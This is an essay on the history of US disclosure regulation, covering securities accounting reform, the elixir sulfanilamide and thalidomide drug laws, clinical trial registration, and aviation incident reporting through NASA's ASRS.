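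Even 1973 is an early date for standardization, because the FASB was only created that year and had yet to set a common format. In the late 1970s congressional investigators asked whether big business dominated the FASB. The board responded by opening its meetings, inviting public comment and writing standards for particular industries. It also dropped a rule that most of its members had to be accountants.

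### From bribery to Enron

Many of the later changes followed a cycle that Fung and colleagues describe. Companies adopt a new practice, creative accounting hides its risks, a scandal or market fall exposes them, and reformers then repair the rules. In 1970, after 160 brokerages had failed, Congress made brokers disclose more about their management and financial stability. In 1977 it extended disclosure again after news that executives had paid bribes and made illegal campaign contributions. Mismanagement at some of the largest companies led the SEC to require reports in 1978 and 1979 on whether directors were independent and attended meetings. Once disclosure rules exist, reformers can improve them after even a fairly small scandal, because they only need to add an item to a form that companies already file. In the 26-country study, too, having one rule made another more likely.

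Some improvements came without a scandal. In the 1990s the SEC required companies to write prospectuses in short, clear sentences without technical vocabulary, because more individuals were investing and many had started to do so online.

A common format makes the information it covers easier to compare, but it also gives companies a reason to move bad news outside it. Enron filed audited accounts in the standard format while keeping large losses in partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. In October 2001, two months before it went bankrupt, it announced a 26% increase in recurring earnings. Congress's audit office concluded that new kinds of business relationships and complex transactions constantly threaten the relevance of financial statements.

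The response was far quicker than in the 1930s. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 2002, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. More scandals, including WorldCom's, had kept up the pressure, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had gone out of business after prosecutors charged it with destroying documents. Congress also had much less to create, because a regulator, a standard-setter and a set of forms already existed. It could concentrate on fixing the way companies' accounts were checked, which had failed.

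According to *Eighteen Major Cases*, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set auditing standards, monitor accounting firms and fine them. It limited the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and required a new partner to take charge of each company's audit every five years. Chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify their companies' reports personally, and securities fraud could bring 25 years in prison. Section 404, which held managers responsible for adequate internal controls, became the most controversial part because outside auditors responded to it with expensive new demands. The SEC separately shortened the deadline for annual reports from 90 days to 60, and for quarterly reports from 45 days to 35.

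The reforms did less for readers of financial reports. At a forum the audit office held in December 2002, participants noted that the basic model of financial reporting had not changed since the 1970s, and that accountants, regulators and company managers still shaped it more than investors did.

### Whether the mandate helped investors

Eight decades after Congress passed the securities laws, the Cato Institute wrote that nobody had a definitive answer on whether they work. If companies were already disclosing what investors needed, the laws prompted by the crash gave investors little new information.

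George Stigler, an economist, made the first serious attempt to test the matter in 1964. As Seligman describes the study, Stigler took industrial shares that companies had first sold in 1923–1928, before the Act, and in 1949–1955, after it, and followed their prices for five years. To remove the effect of booms and slumps, Stigler compared each share with the market:

Relative price = (share price now ÷ price at issue) ÷ (market index now ÷ index at issue)

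A share that rose by 50% while the market rose by 68.5% has a relative price of 1.5 ÷ 1.685, or about 0.89, so its buyer did 11% worse than the market. If disclosure stops companies from overcharging for new shares, those issued after the Act should have higher relative prices. Stigler concluded that the law had made no important difference.

The economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected many errors in the original calculations and found that the later shares did better on average in each of the five years after issue. Stigler's own revised figures showed the same in four of the five, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Relative prices also varied less after the Act. Stigler attributed this to the SEC keeping risky companies out of the market, while Friend and Herman thought better-informed investors had become reluctant to buy risky shares and met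 fewer surprises in the ones they did buy. The data fit both explanations. The test also ignored dividends and differences in how sensitive shares were to market swings. It isn't strong evidence for either side, particularly since much besides securities law had changed between the 1920s and the 1950s.

Hilke's more basic objection is that companies selling shares in the 1920s already faced disclosure rules from the states, the exchange or the railroad regulator, so Stigler was comparing two periods of compulsory disclosure. A proper baseline would have to come from before the Kansas law of 1911, and there is little data that old. If so, Stigler's result doesn't count against compulsory disclosure, but the 1933 Act looks less important, since the objection implies that Congress mostly added a federal layer to existing requirements.

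Research on the 1934 Act points the same way. *Mandatory vs. contractual disclosure in securities markets* examined companies on the New York exchange when they made their first filings under the Act. Prices and trading volumes moved unusually when these companies announced their earnings, but not when the new filings appeared. The filings mainly added information on managers' pay and company ownership, which investors apparently did not think changed the shares' value.

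Benston had earlier found little reaction to annual reports filed with the SEC, and took this as a sign that they were useless. Sommer replied that nobody expected a reaction, because the earnings had usually been public for weeks. He argued that managers had a reason to announce honest figures in the first place because they knew a formal report would follow, with legal liability for errors. Sommer also recalled that a lawyer's insistence on full disclosure had stopped a bond offering by the Penn Central railroad before its collapse, which probably saved investors millions. One story from a serving commissioner is weak evidence, but his argument about honesty can be tested.

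*The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (2020), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that earnings announcements became more informative to investors after the 1934 Act took effect. The Act introduced compulsory reports and stricter enforcement of accounting standards at the same time, so enforcement may have contributed as much to the improvement as disclosure did.

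A cleaner test came in 1964, when Congress extended the 1934 rules to larger companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Some already filed audited accounts and only had to start reporting insiders' holdings and sending shareholders detailed statements before votes. Others had to start all three at once. Researchers could compare companies that the same law affected to different degrees, in the same market and years. A Cato Institute summary of their study puts the gain to shareholders at $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion.

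This evidence suggests that the doubters are right about the largest companies. The exchange had already made those companies disclose most of what their investors cared about, and the federal filings added little. The mandate seems to have done more to make the figures reliable and to help investors in companies that no exchange had disciplined. There is still room for disagreement about the original crisis. Congress justified the 1933 Act partly by finding that better information would have kept investors out of some $25 billion of worthless securities. *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System*, a study of prospectuses from before the Act, defends the mandate against critics such as Mahoney, who has called the idea that earlier disclosure was inadequate "demonstrably wrong."

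Mahoney would keep compulsory disclosure. He thinks it works well for the problem that produced it, insiders who deal with their own company on favourable terms, because shareholders can check a list of payments and interests against what they were promised. He objects that the SEC went on to pursue a much larger aim, helping the market price every share accurately, at a cost that probably exceeds the benefit. Lawmakers have seldom compared the two. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Futility of Cost Benefit Analysis in Financial Disclosure Regulation* (2014) observes that "financial crises breed disclosure mandates" and that the benefits look so obviously large, and the costs so small, that serious analysis seems unnecessary.

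Most of this argument is about whether the law should compel disclosure, and little of it is about whether companies should disclose in the same form. The conglomerates provided some evidence on form. When the SEC proposed in 1969 that companies report results for each line of business, opponents answered that more and more companies were already doing so voluntarily. Sommer replied that those companies might be at a disadvantage against competitors that did not disclose, and that investors could not compare the reports without uniform standards. A later survey covered 70 companies that broke down their earnings by line of business in their SEC filings. Only 45 of them also gave a breakdown in their annual reports to shareholders, and only 33 of those breakdowns were similar to the ones in the filings. Even the filings fell short of a common standard, because professional analysts were still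 unhappy with how the SEC defined a line of business.

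## Drug labels: bills that waited for a disaster

Drug labels took even longer than company accounts to reach a common format. Congress first required American drug makers to put certain facts on their labels in 1906, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not settle what every prescription label must cover, and in what order, until 1979. Two disasters occurred between those dates, elixir sulfanilamide in 1937 and thalidomide in the early 1960s. Both struck while a drug bill was stalled in Congress, so the earlier drafts show which parts of each resulting law came from the disaster and which had already been proposed.

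### Wiley, Sinclair and the 1906 Act

Harvey Wiley became the Agriculture Department's chief chemist in 1883 and campaigned against adulterated food and drugs for more than twenty years. His division published its findings in ten parts between 1887 and 1902, and he fed preservatives to volunteers to see whether they fell ill. Congress still let one food and drug bill after another fail. It moved faster after a contaminated antitoxin killed children in St. Louis, passing the Biologics Act in 1902. That Act is the earliest law in *History of Federal Regulation*'s list of major drug legislation. It licensed the makers of vaccines and similar products but didn't cover most other medicines.

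The Pure Food and Drugs Act followed on June 30, 1906, and popular histories often credit Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, say more cautiously that the book "eased the path" for the Act. The dates support their version, because the Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 4 on February 21, 1906, a few days before the novel came out as a book, although a socialist newspaper had serialised it the year before. The House did not vote until June, so the outcry may have helped there. Congress responded most directly to the novel with a separate law that put federal inspectors in slaughterhouses.

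The 1906 Act required very little disclosure. According to Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a drug maker had to state the quantity of any of twelve listed ingredients, including alcohol, several narcotics, and acetanilid, a painkiller that depressed the heart, but did not have to name anything else in the bottle. The Act also banned false or misleading labels, but in 1911 the Supreme Court held that this ban did not cover claims to cure disease. Congress amended the Act the next year, and prosecutors then had to prove that such a claim was fraudulent as well as false, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy was safe. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract that diabetics took instead of insulin, won an acquittal. The government needed ten years and $75,000 to remove a claim to cure tuberculosis from the label of another product, which had originally been a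 horse liniment.

### Five years in Congress

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, organised a group to write a new law. Most of its members were government officials, and Cavers, a law professor, was one of three outside advisers. The group met drug and food companies that April but didn't show them a draft. Cavers later thought withholding it was a mistake because it made the companies suspicious. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on June 12 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

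Nearly every member of the House had drug or food companies in their district, and newspapers and magazines depended on those companies' advertising. Cavers found that the *New York Times* mentioned the bill on its front page only once in five years, in a report on a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The law barred the FDA from spending public money to lobby Congress, but the agency could explain how the existing Act worked. Its exhibition of worthless and dangerous products that it could not keep off the market became known as the "Chamber of Horrors". The exhibition attracted some notice, partly because the companies attacked it fiercely.

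The bill advanced without a crisis, but companies bargained away parts of it. In 1933 it required the label to give the full formula of any drug not described in the standard reference books. The version of January 1934 required only a list of active ingredients, and the next version dropped the list too. Copeland restored the full formula in January 1935, but by May the Senate had reduced it to a list again. In 1937 the Senate added a requirement that labels state the quantities of 19 named drugs that carried special dangers.

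Two larger disputes had little to do with labels. One was whether the FDA could seize a mislabelled product in many places at once. Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, home of the company that made Vicks, led the effort to limit that power, and the Senate voted 44 to 29 to do so. The other was whether the FDA should police drug advertising or leave it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which lobbied to keep the job. Both houses had passed a version of the bill by June 1936, but it failed that month because the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA control over advertising that affected health.

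### Elixir sulfanilamide

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what happened next. Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, and sent out 633 shipments. It did not test whether the mixture was poisonous, and no law required it to, although published studies had already linked the solvent to kidney damage.

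Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11. The Association's laboratory identified the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The company had already sent telegrams recalling the product, but they did not say that it could kill, and the FDA made the company send stronger ones. Nearly all the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then went looking for the bottles. They searched thousands of order slips and traced patients whom pharmacists had recorded only by a first name and an age. In South Carolina, one inspector found a bottle on a fresh grave, where the dead man's family had placed his medicines.

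Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had distributed. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died. Watkins killed himself. The company's owner said he regretted the deaths but did not feel responsible, because there had been no error in manufacturing.

The FDA could legally seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir". An elixir is an alcoholic solution, and this one contained no alcohol, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no case. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained publicly about having to rely on "a technical and trivial charge". He used the deaths to call for a law requiring all medicines to be safe when used as directed.

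### What the deaths added to the 1938 Act

Carpenter and Sin note that scholars now routinely say regulation follows tragedies. They describe this as an alternative to capture theory, the view that industries get the regulation that suits them. The 1938 Act partly fits both accounts, because the deaths changed one part of the bill while organised interests kept shaping the rest. Cavers's clause-by-clause history makes it possible to date the main drug provisions.

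| Provision | First appeared | Result in 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on drugs that are dangerous when used as the label directs | 1933 | Kept |
| Directions for use and warnings against dangerous uses | 1933–34 | Kept, and warnings became compulsory |
| Warning that a drug may be habit-forming | 1933 | Kept, but officials lost a general power to add drugs to the list |
| Full formula on the label | 1933 | Reduced to active ingredients, with quantities for 19 drugs |
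| Statement that a drug relieves a disease but does not cure it | 1933 | Dropped by 1935 |
| FDA control of advertising | 1933 | Lost to the FTC |
| Evidence of safety before a new drug goes on sale | Late 1937 | Added because of the deaths |
| Leaving out important facts counts as misleading | April 1938 | Kept |

Only the requirement for evidence of safety came directly from the deaths. The clause on leaving out important facts also appeared after the deaths, but Cavers connects it with the problem of how to handle remedies that a few doctors defended against general medical opinion. Most of what the public could read on a label under the new Act came from the drafts of 1933 to 1937.

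The new clause was still the biggest change in the law. A company now had to send the government its safety studies, the drug's ingredients and exact composition, a description of how it was made, samples, and the proposed label. The application took effect after 60 days unless officials refused it, and they could extend that to 180 days. The Securities Act of 1933 had a similar automatic deadline, but investors could read a company's registration statement, while a drug application went to the regulator. The deaths led to a strong duty to disclose facts to the government, but they did not bring back the public disclosures that companies had already removed from the bill.

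Better labels alone would probably not have saved the victims. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, although the FDA could then have seized the elixir for being dangerous. The ingredient list might not have helped, since it covered active ingredients and the poison was the solvent. A company that had not tested its product would not know of any danger to disclose, so the remedy had to include required testing.

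It is less certain that the deaths also got the rest of the bill passed. According to the FDA's own history, public outcry pushed it through Congress, and Ballentine says that the deaths hastened it. Cavers, who was writing within months of the Act and admitted his bias, thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. In his account, the companies feared that defeating every bill would convince customers that they had something to hide, so they aimed for a weak one. Cavers does not describe an aroused public either. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

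Cavers's dates suggest another reason the bill finally moved. In March 1938 Congress gave the FTC control of drug advertising in a separate law, which settled the dispute that had sunk the bill in 1936. A month later the House committee reported out the drug bill. The deaths and the settlement probably both helped, and nobody can say how long the bill would have taken with only one of them.

The deaths did little to weaken opponents who had no connection to the elixir. The Senate approved Copeland's separate bill on new drugs without debate on May 5, 1938, but apple growers kept fighting the main bill because they disliked federal limits on insecticide residue on fruit and wanted courts to have more power to overturn those limits. The House gave them much of what they wanted on June 1 because, as Cavers put it, "apples outweighed arguments". Negotiators from the two chambers then softened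 the provision. President Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25, about eight months after the deaths became known and five years after Copeland introduced the original bill.

### How a bill about prices became a law about evidence

The next major drug law began with hearings on drug prices, which Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, the chair of a subcommittee on monopoly, opened in December 1959. His staff calculated that one company's arthritis tablet contained about 1.6 cents' worth of material, while patients paid nearly 30 cents. Kefauver came to think that poor information contributed to high prices. Doctors were prescribing expensive new brands without good evidence that they worked better than cheap older drugs, or worked at all.

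Kefauver's bill of April 1961 combined a form of price control with disclosure. It would have made companies license patented drugs to competitors after three years, prove that new drugs worked, and display each drug's generic name. In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee severely weakened the bill after a private meeting that excluded Kefauver.

On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug, sold as a sedative in West Germany and many other countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Kelsey received the American application in September 1960. The 60-day rule that Congress adopted after the elixir deaths would have let the drug go on sale automatically, but she repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked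 for more evidence. Ballentine credits the 1938 clause with saving the country from a much greater disaster.

Some Americans were harmed because the company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research, but the United States as a whole largely escaped disaster. The near miss became a political crisis because a newspaper reported it, with photographs of injured children abroad to show what had nearly happened. Congress revived and strengthened the weakened bill, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, less than three months after the newspaper story.

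The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked, defined as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could go on sale, whereas before, a company could sell a drug if the agency didn't object. Companies had to report side effects that appeared later and mention them in advertisements to doctors. The law also let the FDA regulate clinical research, according to the magazine Asterisk. It did not include Kefauver's plan to make companies license their patents.

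The requirement to prove that drugs worked was only loosely connected to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but unsafe. The 1938 law had already given Kelsey enough power to keep it off the market on safety grounds. Congress passed the efficacy rule in 1962 largely because Kefauver had already drafted it and the disaster had made drug companies hard to defend. Unlike the 1938 clause, which was added to an old bill in response to deaths, the efficacy rule predated the disaster and had nearly been lost. Having a draft ready may therefore matter more than how well it fits the disaster. However, Kefauver's draft also included a patent plan aimed at prices, which outrage over birth defects did not help.

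The new requirement led the FDA to ask the National Academy of Sciences to review drugs that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962 with evidence only of safety. The FDA eventually judged that about 1,050 of some 3,400 products, or three in ten, were not effective for the uses on their labels.

### A common label in 1979 and 2006

Even after 1962, prescription labels had no single detailed format. Companies wrote long package inserts for doctors and agreed the wording with the FDA drug by drug, so two inserts could arrange similar facts differently. In June 1979, 17 years after the thalidomide law and 41 years after the elixir law, the FDA issued a general rule requiring the same main sections in the same order: a chemical description, how the drug acts in the body, its approved uses, when not to use it, warnings, precautions, side effects, abuse and dependence where relevant, overdose, dosage,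 and how the drug is supplied. The FDA had proposed the rule in 1975 under its existing powers, and no new disaster forced it to act.

The 1979 format made facts easier to locate but didn't put the most useful ones first. A doctor had to read past the chemistry to reach the approved uses, and the dose came near the end. Labels also grew longer as companies added warnings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The FDA asked doctors how they used labels, proposed a new design in December 2000, and adopted it in January 2006. The new label opens with a half-page summary and a table of contents, and puts serious warnings, uses and dosage ahead of the chemistry. The summary lists recent major changes to the label and the year the FDA first approved the drug.

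Design of the new label format began before the drug scandals of 2004, though the scandals may have made it easier to finish. The format covered new drugs and those approved in the previous five years, with staggered deadlines. Makers of older drugs could keep the 1979 layout, so doctors had to use both formats for years.

Drug labels' headings became fully standardized, but some of the numbers under them still vary with the design of the trial, so they aren't always comparable between drugs. One drug's trials may show more headaches than another's only because the researchers asked about headaches at every visit. FDA guidance on the 2006 format recommends that labels warn readers not to compare side-effect rates from different drugs' trials directly.

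### Trial registration

The evidence behind a label can also be incomplete. If a company runs five trials and publishes only the two that went well, doctors who read the journals will overrate the drug. A public registry helps because researchers record each trial, and the outcome they plan to measure, before they know the results. Outsiders can then see which trials went unpublished and whether researchers switched to an outcome that looked better.

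In 1997 Congress required a public registry of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. No scandal prompted the law. Patient groups wanted the registry mainly so that sick people could find trials to join. The National Institutes of Health opened it, as ClinicalTrials.gov, in February 2000. But the law set no specific penalty for failing to register, and many companies ignored the requirement or entered very little.

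Pressure grew in June 2004, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers. The company denied wrongdoing but settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. In September, editors of leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would no longer publish unregistered trials. Trials that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, had to be publicly registered before the first patient joined, while those already under way had until September 13.

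The editors had no legal power over drug companies, but they controlled what their journals published. A favourable trial in a major journal helps to sell a drug, and academic careers depend on publication. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, found that the number of registered trials rose 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 before the editors' deadline to 22,714 after it. The editors' condition also applied in every country whose researchers wanted to publish in those journals, while the 1997 law covered only trials under American drug rules.

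The editors achieved this without a new statute, but only after a scandal. They acted three months after the Paxil lawsuit, although researchers had been calling for a registry since at least 1986. The condition also left two large gaps, because it did not require researchers to report their results, and a company that never meant to publish a trial had no reason to fear rejection. Companies also left the main outcome blank in about a quarter of the studies they registered during those five months, which made it impossible to check those entries for switched outcomes.

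The Vioxx affair kept the subject in front of Congress. On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller, which millions of people had taken, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congressional hearings examined what the company and the FDA had known. In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski used results that GlaxoSmithKline had posted as part of the Paxil settlement to link the company's diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks.

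Congress passed a much stronger law in September 2007. It required companies and researchers to register most trials beyond the earliest stage, for any disease, and to post results in a common format, usually within a year of finishing. At first, the results requirement covered drugs that the FDA had approved. Penalties could reach $10,000 a day. The law filled both gaps that the editors had left, but officials were slow to enforce it. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had posted results by the one-year deadline, and that the FDA had not yet fined anyone. The editors' rule was narrower, but researchers knew that a journal could check their registration when they submitted a paper.

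## Aviation: reporting accidents, then reporting near misses

Unlike drug makers, who fought Congress over almost every line of their labels, the young American aviation industry asked Congress to regulate it. The resulting 1926 law ordered the government to investigate crashes and publish the causes. A national system for reporting near misses came fifty years later, after a crash that killed 92 people. Six weeks before that crash, another airline's crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and survived.

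### Accident reports without a founding disaster

In the early 1920s, no federal law stopped anyone from building a plane and selling rides in it. Crashes were common, and manufacturers believed that passengers and investors would stay away until the federal government set safety standards. Under the Air Commerce Act of May 1926, the Department of Commerce began to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and light the main air routes. The act also required the department to "investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents."

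No airline disaster prompted the Act, since American airlines still carried only a few thousand passengers a year. The nearest thing to a crisis was military. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 men, and Colonel Billy Mitchell of the Army publicly accused military leaders of criminal negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation, which also recommended a bureau for civil flying. Bills to regulate civil aviation had been before Congress for years, so the scandal probably affected the Act's timing more than its content.

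Fung and colleagues found that companies seldom see the advantages of a disclosure regime before it exists. Aviation is only a partial exception, because the companies mainly wanted licences and lit airways, and the clause on publishing the causes of accidents came with them. Officials were slow to apply that clause fully. They published statistics but generally withheld their findings on particular crashes, partly for fear of lawsuits. Pressure to publish grew after a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. In 1934 Congress made the department publish the probable cause of serious accidents, and barred the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits over those accidents. As with mortgage lending, a crisis seems to have strengthened a disclosure rule that had been adopted without one.

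In 1928 a committee of the government's aeronautical research agency published a 14-page common method for classifying accidents, because different organisations had been using different categories and definitions. Aviation had a common format two years after its mandate, while securities regulation took about forty years to get from a mandate to uniform accounting. But government officials compiled the accident reports, and they had no profits to protect by choosing definitions that made them look better.

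No particular disaster prompted the international rules either. In 1944 delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago to plan for civil aviation after the war. Article 26 of their convention requires a country to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft crashes on its territory and kills or seriously injures someone. The country must let the aircraft's home state send observers and must share its findings with that state. The delegates left the procedure for inquiries to a new body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its specialists drafted the procedure in 1946 and 1947, and its council adopted it in 1951 as Annex 13. Under later editions, investigators follow a standard layout for their final report and aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

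Neither the 1926 Act nor Annex 13 was strictly anticipatory, because an aeroplane had first killed a passenger in 1908, but both came before air travel became a mass business. Governments expected traffic to grow and already knew what kind of harm would grow with it. Accidents also suit compulsory reporting because wreckage is hard to hide, whereas the only evidence of a near miss may be the memory of a crew with good reason to keep quiet.

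### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, high winds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the Boeing 727 was still 44 nautical miles out when the controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain told the first officer, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*.

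The captain had taken 1,800 feet from the chart's side view, which covered only the last few miles. The chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the hills they still had to cross. The captain noticed that figure on the way down but decided that the controller's clearance overrode it. The crew believed that a controller would not clear them until no obstacles remained in their path, while the controller expected them to follow the chart. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from the airport.

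In October a United Airlines crew had also descended to 1,800 feet too early on this approach. They landed safely and realised how low they had been only when they checked the chart afterwards. They reported the mistake through a program United had started that January, which let pilots do so anonymously and without punishment. The airline then reminded its pilots that "cleared for approach" generally meant they were responsible for keeping a safe altitude themselves.

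NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes this as a warning that stayed inside one company. Pilots at other airlines never received it, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had heard about the problem. According to the NTSB, United contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles, came away believing that controllers would monitor such flights on radar when they had time, and decided that it had nothing to recommend. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that followed, remembers the FAA's response differently. In *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, she recalls the agency saying that it did not know what to do with the information.

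TWA had written to the FAA in July 1970, warning that clearances without altitudes could be disastrous. The FAA promised a study, sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December, and cancelled the notice the following June. The Air Force had raised the same problem. A better reporting channel could have warned TWA's pilots about the October incident, but it would not have made the FAA act on the warnings it already had.

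The NTSB's five members disagreed about the cause of the crash. Three blamed the crew's decision to descend and the unclear procedures that led to it. The other two blamed the controller for not giving an altitude and the pilot for not asking for one. The disagreement made little difference for later flights into Dulles, because on either view controllers needed to include an altitude in the clearance.

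### Why pilots distrusted the FAA's program

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing testified that people did not report hazards because they feared punishment. In the spring of 1975 the FAA launched a reporting program and promised to waive penalties for those who reported promptly, except in cases of crimes, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The FAA had already offered immunity for reports of near collisions in the air between 1968 and 1971. In April 1975 a government task force praised the agency for having "reestablished" a no-fault program, according to *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

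Pilots were suspicious because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA's deputy head, James Dow, acknowledged this in the agency's staff magazine, comparing the arrangement to "putting the fox in charge of the chickens" (FAA, 1976). One pilot had written in to say that anyone stupid enough to accept the offer should be grounded for mental incompetence. People who had contributed to the earlier study of near collisions also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980).

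Connell recalls that the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports, and suggested NASA instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and researchers at its Ames Research Center were already studying human error in aviation. Pilots' groups and other aviation organisations agreed to recommend the new system to their members after the FAA changed it to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

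Connell says that the FAA's program had received no reports after six months, but the FAA counted about 1,500 serious reports in the program's first year. NASA received 1,464 reports in three months, according to its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). That was roughly four times the FAA's monthly rate, under a very similar penalty waiver, even though NASA asked for more personal details. The comparison is imperfect because aviation groups were by then encouraging their members to take part. But the groups' support depended on reports going to NASA instead of the FAA, so the waiver alone had not been enough.

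A promise of confidentiality is easier to believe when a neutral party receives the reports. If the FAA received them, it would hold the reporter's name and could only promise to ignore it. NASA returns the name to the reporter and keeps no copy, so it would have little to hand over even if a later FAA chief changed the policy. The FAA helps pay for the system, though, so NASA isn't completely independent of the regulator.

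### From report to alert

Suppose an airline pilot misunderstands a clearance and descends 1,000 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. The pilot can file a report with NASA online or on paper. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and anyone else who sees a hazard can file one too. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026, while controllers filed 3%.

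The form has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details, followed by space to describe what happened. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days. They look first for crimes and accidents, which the promise of confidentiality does not cover. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the names still attached.

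An analyst may telephone the pilot for more details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved (an airport may become "ZZZ", for example) and combine reports about the same event. They sort the details into standard categories and destroy the originals. Pilots can tell the story in plain words because NASA's staff convert it to the common format, whereas companies reporting their accounts or labeling drugs must fill in the standard form themselves. But this work takes time, and only about 7% of reports reach the public database, according to AOPA.

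If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, analysts send an alert, without names, to an organisation that could fix it. They issue bulletins for urgent hazards and milder notices for the rest, and they discuss some of the hazards with the FAA in a monthly call. NASA does not investigate the reports and cannot order anyone to act. For example, after pilots complained of blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert, NASA issued an alert, and the plant eventually repositioned the mirrors.

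Recipients of NASA's alerts often do not reply. In the program's first quarter, NASA sent 130 bulletins and received responses about 108, and Billings and colleagues reported that action was under way on 70. Between 1999 and 2006, only 24% to 36% of alerts drew a response each year, according to archived ASRS figures. Reports have grown from about 400 a month at the start to 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

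### What voluntary reports cannot measure

As with hospital errors, these totals do not show how often mistakes happen. If each reported incident produces one report, then:

Number of reports = number of incidents × share of incidents that people report

Suppose incidents fall from 10,000 to 8,000 a year while the share reported rises from 10% to 15%. Reports then rise from 1,000 to 1,200. Flying has become safer, but anyone who treats the reports as a count of incidents will conclude it has become more dangerous.

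Controllers used to file about 1% of the reports NASA received. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* records that their share rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, when a separate program for controllers was feeding in reports. Nobody attributes this increase to controllers making ten times as many mistakes.

A rise in reports doesn't prove that safety culture is improving either. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called a surge in 2023 a sign of a healthy safety culture. The article compared the figures with those for 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. NASA's annual totals were 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023, so most of the surge was probably a recovery.

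The accounts are also subjective. The FAA warns that nobody investigates the reports or checks their accuracy, except for those that lead to alerts. The reference page *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* adds that people often mistake the database for a statistically valid sample. Estimating the true rate of incidents requires a count of flights and data that does not depend on volunteers, such as recordings from every flight. The reports are more useful for explaining errors. William Reynard, then the director of ASRS, argued in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that investigators can usually establish what happened in a crash but have more trouble learning why. Fear of lawsuits may keep even surviving crew members from admitting mistakes. People involved in near misses seldom face that risk, and Reynard found them willing to explain their mistakes if they were promised protection.

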